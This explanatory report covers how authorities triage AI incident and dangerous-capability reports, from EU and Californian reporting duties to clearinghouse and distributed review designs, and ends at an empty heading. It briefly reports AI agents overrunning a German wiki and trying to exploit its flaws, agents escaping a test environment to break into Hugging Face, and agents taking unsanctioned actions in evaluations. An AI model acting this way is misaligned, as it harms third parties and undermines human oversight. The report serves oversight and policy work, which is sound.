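# Screening large numbers of AI incident and dangerous-capability reports with shared review teams

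## What is reported about AI systems, to whom, and what a first review must decide

Companies, researchers and members of the public now send public authorities reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and reports of what a model managed to do in a test. Few offices receive these reports, chiefly the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels and California's Office of Emergency Services. The legal duties behind them are recent. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Staff in each office must decide which reports to read first, who should assess them, and how to record the judgement so that a colleague can check it.

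### Incidents, near misses and capability findings

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether near misses also count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, includes "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which offers its definition as a common benchmark for governments, counts only events that led to harm. The word "incident" was itself a compromise. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk on the history of the database, McGregor (2026) recalls that "accident" was rejected because it leaves out intentional harm, and "vulnerability"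 because a vulnerability is not an event.

A capability finding is evidence, usually from tests, that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it to do so. It needs a different kind of proof than an incident does.

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of software agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave links and hints for later agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four security researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and traced them to 3,103 agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. A reviewer of that report has to reconstruct what happened from the wiki's edit history, the dates, an account of what the site's owners lost, and OpenAI's own logs, since an agent's statement that it belongs to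 OpenAI proves little. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, and a failed attempt would be a near miss.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model broke into a simulated company network in six of twenty attempts. There is no victim to interview and no damage to measure. The reviewer needs to know how closely the simulation resembled a real network, what tools the model had, whether the laboratory had switched off its safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the most the model could do, which they call elicitation. Six successes show that the model can break in under those conditions. Zero successes might have shown only that the testers gave up early. Incident reports don't raise this problem because they describe something that has already happened, such as the overrunning of the German wiki.

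A single case can be both an incident and evidence of a dangerous capability. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These were capability tests that turned into incidents. A reviewer has to read the same logs twice, once to establish what happened to the affected systems or people and once to assess what the model can do.

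Triage is the first review of a submission, in which someone decides whether it is in scope, how urgent it is and who handles it. A shared review team is a pool of reviewers who assess submissions for more than one authority, sector or laboratory. The reviewer writes an assessment memo, a short standard document that records the claim, the evidence, the judgement, the confidence and the next step. In a memo on the wiki case, the reviewer would present OpenAI's account alongside the researchers' count, state a level of confidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and name whoever has to act next.

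### Who must report, and by when

Legislators have mostly defined narrower terms than "incident". Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have already happened, so near misses don't count.

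California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. The first three are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth does not require that anyone has been harmed, but it excludes deception that occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which keeps capability findings out.

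The table sets out the duties. The incident deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues, the wording of Article 55 from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Californian size thresholds from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
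|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most advanced models) | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
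| California SB 53, incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case |
| California SB 53, internal use | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |

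On paper, Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incident reporting, has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product. Article 73 is in another chapter, and the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, contains no exception for it. The adopted text is narrower than the planned delay as described by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, which listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties.

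On the most natural reading, the Article 73 deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days exist in law but will apply to almost nobody until December 2027. This is an inference from the text, and a regulator could argue otherwise. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. The amending regulation also exempts any high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates, unless its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The European Commission published draft guidance and a draft form for Article 73 reports before the postponement, on the assumption that the duty would start to apply in August 2026.

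The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) is already in force. Its chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission included an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer whose agents overrun a website must report "without undue delay", but the article itself sets no number of days, so how long that allows is a matter of judgement.

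New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as finally amended, adopts California's category of "critical safety incident" for reporting. An earlier version tied reporting to a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Where the reports arrive

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems in their own territory. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendment gave the Office exclusive charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and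 of AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines. The Office will also receive serious-incident reports about high-risk systems among these, and must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider is based.

The national part of this arrangement is unfinished. Forkast, a news site, reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities in June 2026. That figure may be unreliable, but the amending regulation gives delays in establishing national authorities as a reason for the postponement.

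People with no duty to report can use three further routes. The complaints tool is the broadest. Any person or organisation may use it to allege that a provider or deployer has broken the AI Act, provided that the AI Office supervises the system. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says this includes consumers, companies and public interest groups, none of whom needs a professional connection to the provider. Complainants enter the country, a detailed description and their identity in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* and receive a reference number.

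The second public route is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such a company allege that the model's provider has neglected its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. The company must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for the allegation and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it.

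People with inside knowledge can use a whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, before the other two, and is the only one of the three that allows anonymity. A secure inbox lets the AI Office put questions to a source whose name it does not know. The deadlines in the table apply to those who report, but this tool also comes with deadlines for the reviewers. According to eucrim, a source gets confirmation within seven working days, learns within fourteen whether the AI Office is competent to handle the case, and hears about follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

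California runs a single portal for reports of critical safety incidents and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both developers and members of the public to the portal, where both submit in confidence. The summaries are the closest thing in Californian law to regular reporting of capability findings, because a developer may use its strongest models internally before anyone outside has access. But the law requires only a summary of the developer's self-assessment, so a reviewer who wants the test conditions will have to ask for them.

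Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Most reporting duties use channels created under older regimes, and only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. In the other nineteen jurisdictions, the laboratory decides whether to send a capability finding to the state.

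### The five decisions of a first review

Before a full assessment starts, the first reviewer must decide whether a report is in scope, whether it duplicates one already on file, how urgent it is, whether it is credible enough to pursue, and who should handle it. There is no agreed way to make these decisions for AI reports. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone should standardise triage across the field, and point out that without shared categories one body's "severe" cannot be compared with another's.

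A first review must decide whether a report is in scope, which proved difficult for the most conspicuous AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The statutory definition suggests why. Nobody was killed or injured, and the deception clause protects a developer from its own model, while the victim here was a third party. OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. In Brussels, by contrast, when Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive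 vice-president for technology, was asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) had reported incidents of this type, she said that they had. A team that reviews for both authorities would therefore need two answers on scope for the same event. People disagree about where the threshold should be, but the reviewer has to apply the existing one.

Duplicate reports can be hard to spot because one incident may be reported by several sources. The wiki case could reach the AI Office as OpenAI's own report, the four researchers' published investigation, a complaint from the site's owner and an anonymous message from an engineer. A reviewer who deletes three of these loses the means of checking the fourth. It is less clear how to treat the 3,103 agents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many,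 and how to count harm that one model spreads across many deployments. These questions have no settled answers, and they matter because small events can add up. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act in which Gomez and colleagues found no mechanism for aggregating related incidents that each fall below the threshold, so a reviewer who links such reports does so without any provision in the statutes.

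Legal deadlines limit how long a company may wait to report, but they don't indicate how urgently a reviewer should read the report. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day may concern something that stopped two weeks ago or something still going on. The agents on the German wiki were active for more than seven weeks, and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when OpenAI's report came in. The reviewer therefore has to look for signs of urgency in the report itself, above all whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone can undo it. Gomez and colleagues found no legal route for escalating a case on the ground that its harm would be irreversible. The urgency of a capability finding depends instead on when people outside the laboratory get the model, and a quarterly summary may well arrive after that date.

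At this stage, a claim is credible enough if it deserves more work, which is a lower bar than being true. The bar must be lower because early reports are thin by design. The Commission's form covers what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves the root causes to a final report. The reviewer also cannot treat the company's account as complete. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. Sidhu and colleagues cite some supporting evidence, a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. An outsider's complaint with no logs attached may therefore be the first sign of a real incident. For a capability finding, the reviewer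 has no second witness to look for, so credibility depends on whether the laboratory has described the test well enough for someone else to repeat it.

The reviewer must also decide who takes the case. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects applicants unlawfully. If the company that trained the underlying model also built the tool, the AI Office is in charge. If another firm built it on the same model, the case belongs to a national authority, unless the fault lies in the model, in which case the AI Office is involved. The reviewer often cannot know this on the first day. Mistakes are slow to correct because the AI Office may refer a complaint to a national authority only with the complainant's consent, and when a national authority asks the Office to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will. The choice of recipient also depends on the nature of the harm. McGregor separates accidents,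 security incidents (where the AI system is the target) and misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security matter once there are guardrails. If a hosted model was supposed to refuse a request and complied, security staff should see the report. A reviewer has many places to send a report. McGregor counts roughly 23 existing bodies in incident reporting, seven concerned with AI and algorithmic incidents, and 19 centres through which industries share information about threats.

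### How many reports there are

The public databases have the longest record. Schwab and colleagues, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the AI Incident Database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55 percent. The database counts reports separately because several can describe one incident. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, gathered over eight years, or about 64 a month. Anyone may submit a report, and a human reviews each one. McGregor calls them "6,173 debates", which gives some idea of the work involved.

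The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds events in news coverage, works at a larger scale. It recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and a peak of 844 a month in early 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe a sharper increase since January 2025, so monthly counts may have passed that peak.

Neither series measures how dangerous AI has become, because both depend on what journalists and volunteers notice, and both rise when more people use the technology. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming more common and safer per mile, so crashes could rise even as the risk of each journey falls. This limitation matters less when planning a review team, because the team has to read the reports it receives regardless of why they arrived.

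There is no comparable series for the statutory channels. The Office of Emergency Services gives no count on its reporting page. The AI Office does not appear to have published one either, and it probably lacks a complete figure. On 6 November 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen explained that reports come in but the Commission has no overall view.

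High volume in the statutory channels is therefore still a forecast, and it could easily prove wrong for some of them. SB 53 sets its threshold so high that California might receive only a handful of incident reports a year from developers, and Article 73 will produce few before December 2027. Large numbers of reports are more likely to come through channels with no threshold of harm, such as the EU's complaints tool, which any person or organisation may use in any of the EU's official languages.

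## The case for one central team that receives and routes every report

The simplest remedy for having too many places to send reports is a clearinghouse, a central body that receives every report, ranks it and passes it to those who can act. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) drew up a detailed plan for a US clearinghouse after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. The plan covers findings of dual-use capabilities but not incidents. A dual-use capability is something a model can do that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, though defenders can sometimes use it too.

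### What a central team could do better

The first argument for a central team is speed. When a laboratory finds that its model can do something dangerous, defenders have a head start only until attackers know about the capability and can get hold of a model that has it. Defenders lose some of that time whenever a finding is left with someone who cannot act on it.

Some of the delay comes from working out whom to tell. O'Brien and colleagues quote a guide to reporting software flaws, in which the finder keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left. An outside researcher who doesn't know whom to tell may post the finding online, where attackers can read it, or may let the matter drop. A central office gives that researcher one place to send the report, and it spares companies from building a relationship with every agency that has an interest in AI.

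A central team would also let agencies share AI experts. Existing federal hotlines for cyber incidents and whistleblowers don't have AI experts on staff by default, and it would be expensive for every agency to hire its own. O'Brien and colleagues budget $400,000 a year for each post in their central office.

Perhaps the best argument for a central team is that it could notice patterns no single company can see. AI companies seldom share test results with one another, because they fear losing trade secrets and are unsure whether antitrust law allows it. Suppose three companies each notice a modest gain in their models' ability to plan a chemical synthesis. None of the results is alarming alone, but a team that had all three might suspect that the next generation of models will be dangerous, and could ask other developers to test for this ability. Several of the experts worried about small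 gains slowly accumulating in this way. But the team could detect this only if companies reported small gains as well as large ones, and the plan leaves such detailed monitoring for later.

### One finding, from the laboratory to the working group

In the earlier example, a laboratory's new model broke into a simulated company network in six of twenty attempts. Suppose that the simulated company was a water utility and the model is still unreleased. The laboratory's own staff found this, so the laboratory reports it. Contracted testers, government evaluators, independent researchers and whistleblowers could also submit reports. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report by law, and others could choose to.

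The laboratory fills in a standard form. It identifies the model, marks how sensitive the information is, and fully reports the dangerous-capability tests it ran during training and before release, with their results. These include the fourteen failed attempts and any other test in which the model achieved nothing. The laboratory also describes its safeguards and the computing power it used for training. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a competitor or a spy would want.

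The report goes to the central office, which O'Brien and colleagues call the coordinator. At this stage, its staff check only that the laboratory has put the finding in the right category, so that a cyber result doesn't end up with biologists. They don't try to establish whether the model can really break into a water utility. This keeps the office small, but a report based on a poorly designed test can get past the coordinator and take up the time of the agency that receives it.

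The coordinator would rank the finding on a scale that does not exist yet. O'Brien and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write it with industry, modeled on a system that sorts software flaws into levels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The level depends on factors such as how far an attacker could automate the attack and how badly the public would suffer. The water-utility finding would rate high on both, though a reviewer might choose a level below "Act" because nobody outside the laboratory has the model. Words like "high" need agreed meanings, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, because one reader may think of ten expected deaths and another of a thousand.

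The coordinator would then send the report to a whole working group at once. There would be six groups, each covering one type of risk, and existing agencies would lead most of them. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group on biological weapons, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead the one on cyberattacks. If the threat could kill hundreds of people, the President and the National Security Council would also be told.

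CISA now does the work that the coordinator skipped. It repeats the test, using testing capacity that the plan asks Congress to fund. If the result holds up, CISA alerts the National Security Council, while the laboratory tightens security around the model and restricts its release. Federal agencies then work with the laboratory to use the model to find weak points in real utilities and get them patched. In a similar scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, an American adversary builds an equally capable model a year later and its attacks achieve very little. That outcome depends on the utilities patching their systems before the adversary catches up.

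One group has no natural leader, because no agency is responsible for models that act on their own or escape control. The coordinator would lead that group until a better owner appeared. Reports on the agents that overran the German wiki and on those that broke into Hugging Face would both go to this group, so the small central office might have ended up running the busiest group. In 2024 the group could still pass for a leftover category.

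O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is roughly 7 to 67 reports per person. They expect most reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models about once a quarter. The contribution from independent researchers is uncertain, but O'Brien and colleagues assume they would send more reports of lower quality.

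### Where to put it, and a looser alternative

O'Brien and colleagues listed four possible homes for the coordinator without choosing one. In a shorter companion memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024), Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau knew the hardware, had contacts among the companies that rent out computing power, and was already receiving reports. Axios reported in *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) that developers had begun sending the department safety test results that January under an executive order by President Biden. But nobody had told the bureau to coordinate anything, and it shared little with other agencies. Kraprayoon and colleagues asked Congress to give the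 bureau that job, the money for it and a firmer legal basis.

The other three candidates also had advantages. The US AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, so companies might speak to it more freely. CISA had run information-sharing across government and industry for years, and the Department of Energy had classified facilities for testing.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes centralising the rules instead. Under its "federated" framework, a single authority sets minimum requirements for reporting AI incidents, and individual agencies or private bodies adapt them. A health regulator might add questions about patient privacy, for instance, but its reports would still contain the same core information as a transport regulator's. The framework combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary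 reports and reports from the public, because CSET found that each kind alone misses incidents. CSET cites American health care, where voluntary schemes left gaps and produced data that nobody could compare. It also wants an independent board to investigate the causes of serious incidents.

The word "federated" can mislead here because O'Brien and colleagues also use it, for a plan in which one office receives the reports and many agencies respond. In CSET's framework, many bodies may receive reports as long as they follow common rules. Those rules would make the reports comparable, but a researcher would still have to find the right agency, and nobody would notice a pattern across sectors unless the agencies forwarded their reports.

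### What has happened since 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security soon lost the basis for its role when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. The revocation ended the reporting requirements. The companion memo had suggested voluntary agreements as a fallback in case this happened.

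MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, began collecting reports of AI incidents in October 2024. Anyone can submit a case, and a group of trusted members receives the anonymised data. The sender's organisation is also considered for membership, which gives companies a reason to contribute.

Washington did open a clearinghouse in 2026, but it handles reports of software flaws. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which started in July under the name Gold Eagle. A White House official quoted by Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, said that it would stop participants from scanning for the same flaws twice, check that the flaws were real, and have engineers from government and industry rank and fix them.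 If the laboratory in the example sent its finding there, Gold Eagle could deal with the holes that the model had used to get into the network, but some other office would have to assess what the model's skill means for everyone else's network.

Another section of the same order comes closer to creating a way to receive capability findings. It provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, and does not consider biological or chemical risks in that decision.

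A bill from the same month is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases.

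The White House has since taken up incident reporting itself. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the force is developing a process for incident reports and considering whether to make them mandatory. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the force already calls reporting a national security duty, but the outlet found no information on how anyone would enforce it. The case that prompted these statements shows how incidents are reported in the meantime. After one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, the company dealt directly with both the department and the White House.

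Practitioners are still asking for basics such as common reporting formats and coordinated information-sharing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists both among the recommendations from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended.

There appears to be no published evaluation of a working AI clearinghouse. The closest evidence is expert opinion about Gold Eagle, reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month after the launch, the experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding what to patch first. The plan by O'Brien and colleagues is based on interviews, comparisons with cybersecurity and two invented scenarios. Nobody knows how long such an office would take to route a report, or how often it would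 send one to the wrong place.

### The objections, and how the proponents answer them

A single office can become a bottleneck, because companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trouble that the CyberTipline, an American hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, has had in managing its reports. They suggest that the central office should be "a floor (rather than a ceiling)", so that a company that already knows the right official in the health department can still call that official directly. Known experts could sign their reports electronically so that the system flags them as urgent, although an unknown researcher with an important finding would then wait longer.

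Their main protection against overload, though, is a narrow remit. They were wary of a centre for all AI risks partly because they thought the volume of reports might be enormous, and figures from public incident collections suggest they were right. The AI Incident Database takes in about 770 reports a year, which is within the planned range, but the OECD monitor's peak rate would mean about 10,000 a year, ten times the upper limit. So the best-developed case for a central team is for one that receives only a small class of reports. A case for a team that receives every report would have to include a much larger budget.

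The office would also be an attractive target for theft, since it would hold the most alarming test results from every major laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues reply that it should collect as little as possible, classify what it holds and keep trade secrets off the form. This only partly solves the problem, because leaving out training techniques makes a model harder to copy, but a thief would still learn which models can do what, and the whole plan depends on attackers not knowing that. The proposed form also asks where the training computers are and how the company plans to respond to an incident. Both would help someone planning to steal the model itself.

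Companies also have reason to hesitate because a report can be used against them. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that submits its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. O'Brien and colleagues want legal protection for companies that report, like that in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Without it, the companies with the most to hide will tend not to report through a voluntary channel.

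Recent events have most strengthened the objection that a central office depends on one government's priorities. The AI Safety Institute, one of the four proposed homes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. In June, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Former officials told the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people see an advantage in this because a body close to the President may get more attention and money, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the center's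 tests seemed to have had little influence on the decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The comparison is imperfect because the center tests models and doesn't route reports. Still, counting the revoked order at the Bureau of Industry and Security, political decisions have disrupted two of the four candidates within about two years of the proposal.

O'Brien and colleagues require an impartial coordinator, with funding and staff that keep it independent. They describe a fallback outside government, similar to the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. Such a body might not need a new law and could probably hire more easily. According to the companion memo, it might need protection from antitrust suits if it passed information between companies. O'Brien and colleagues still prefer a government office, because the reports bear on national security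 and need heavy protection.

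## The case for dividing review among several bodies

Even the central clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues planned would leave the hardest part of the review, testing whether a finding is real, to other agencies. Supporters of distributed review would go further and let several bodies judge reports under their own authority, with a small central office or none.

### Knowledge, capacity and a second opinion

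AI incidents tend to happen during some other activity. If a hospital's model suggests ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, a reviewer needs to know whether nurses normally catch such errors or whether this patient was lucky. A health regulator employs people who can answer that question, which an AI office probably doesn't.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Pesticides may be the closest match for general-purpose AI, because many people handle the product and it can harm people who never bought it. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals, most state governments, several federal agencies and the World Health Organization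 all help report pesticide incidents or share the data. Wei and Heim suspect that AI's routes to its users could be at least as complicated.

The second argument is that a small central office can read only a limited number of reports. If each sector's regulator reviews its own, a surge in hospital cases doesn't delay the ones from banks. An authority can also recognise more outside reviewers as the work grows. But there have to be enough qualified people, and dividing AI reports among 27 national authorities doesn't ensure that each one has someone who can read an agent's logs.

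Several bodies can also correct one another. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 percent that other sources had also reported. This is better evidence for collecting reports from several sources than for having several bodies judge them. A second judge can catch the first one's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on how often trained reviewers disagree about the same case.

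### Dividing by territory and sector

In the EU, national authorities decide most cases that don't concern general-purpose models, and the Commission settles disagreements between them. Suppose the Dutch authority finds that a recruitment tool endangers applicants' rights and orders it off the Dutch market. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, whose own authorities normally have three months to object. If one does, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the Dutch measure was justified. If none does, the measure stands and the other authorities have to take corresponding steps.

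The Commission itself reviews general-purpose models, so any check on its judgment has to come from another body. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who are independent of the companies. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the most heavily regulated class. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may use its powers to demand documents or test the model, but it doesn't have to. If the panel and the AI Office disagree about how dangerous a model is, the panel can record its view but cannot order an investigation.

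The people involved are still working out how these bodies will cooperate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, discussed possible cooperation in November with the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests.

Both the panel and the AI Office also need facts that the companies hold. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, it asked how they had changed their risk assessment and security after the year's incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity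 to verify those declarations, including test results. Without that capacity, a second body would mostly be reviewing the same company-supplied information as the first.

### A lead reviewer and a second reviewer

When a company applies to sell a new medicine across the EU, the European Medicines Agency uses two reviewers. A committee of experts from the national medicines agencies appoints one member as rapporteur, to lead the assessment, and another as co-rapporteur. Each works with a team, usually from a national agency, and the co-rapporteur's team examines the evidence for itself. Other committee members comment on the assessments before the whole committee gives its opinion.

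If a procedure like this one were applied to the laboratory whose unreleased model broke into a simulated water utility in six of twenty attempts, a lead team in Sweden might ask for the logs of all twenty attempts and conclude that the model is dangerous. A second team in Spain might read the same logs and conclude that the testers had left the simulated network far easier to enter than a real one. Neither team could overrule the other. The committee would question the laboratory about the network's defences and look for a consensus. If it found none, the majority's view would become the committee's opinion, with the dissenters' reasons attached. For medicines, a company that dislikes the committee's opinion can ask for a re-examination led by a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The European Commission then takes the legal decision.

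The weakness is speed. The medicines committee has up to 210 days to assess a standard application, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. That is much too slow for a first review of an AI incident, when somebody may need to act the same day. Two full assessments also require twice as many experts, who are scarce. The method makes more sense for a few capability findings each year that bear on an important decision, such as whether a laboratory should release a model.

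Companies pay fees for the assessment, and the agency passes part of the money to the national bodies that do the work. The committee chooses the reviewers, so companies pay for a review without picking who carries it out. This arrangement would also work for AI reports, however quickly they had to be reviewed.

### Successive readings

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes in far more reports and spends much less time on each. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers voluntarily report hazards and mistakes to it. The FAA had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the system.

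At least two analysts read each report. They first look for hazards that need immediate action, and NASA alerts the FAA or another authority when they find one. They then classify the report and try to establish what caused the event. An analyst can phone the reporter to clarify something before NASA removes the identifying details. Working in this order helps a tired reviewer avoid confusing the question of whether anyone is in danger now with the question of why the event happened.

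NASA decides what to flag and the FAA decides how to respond, so a disagreement between two NASA analysts matters less than one between two medicines reviewers. Neither analyst can ground a pilot or fine an airline, and an unnecessary alert takes up some of the FAA's time. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. That is about forty times the maximum O'Brien and colleagues planned for their AI clearinghouse. Wei and Heim also cite findings that the reports regularly reveal hazards and contain information unavailable elsewhere. The ASRS total shows that people will report in very large numbers when they trust the recipient, but it doesn't show how many people NASA would need to read AI reports, which could be longer and more technical.

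NASA also runs a copy of this system for the American railways, but it has done badly. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA ran both systems, so a neutral recipient is clearly not enough for success. Wei and Heim attribute the success of ASRS partly to the FAA involving the industry in its design from an early stage.

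### Delegating to recognised outsiders

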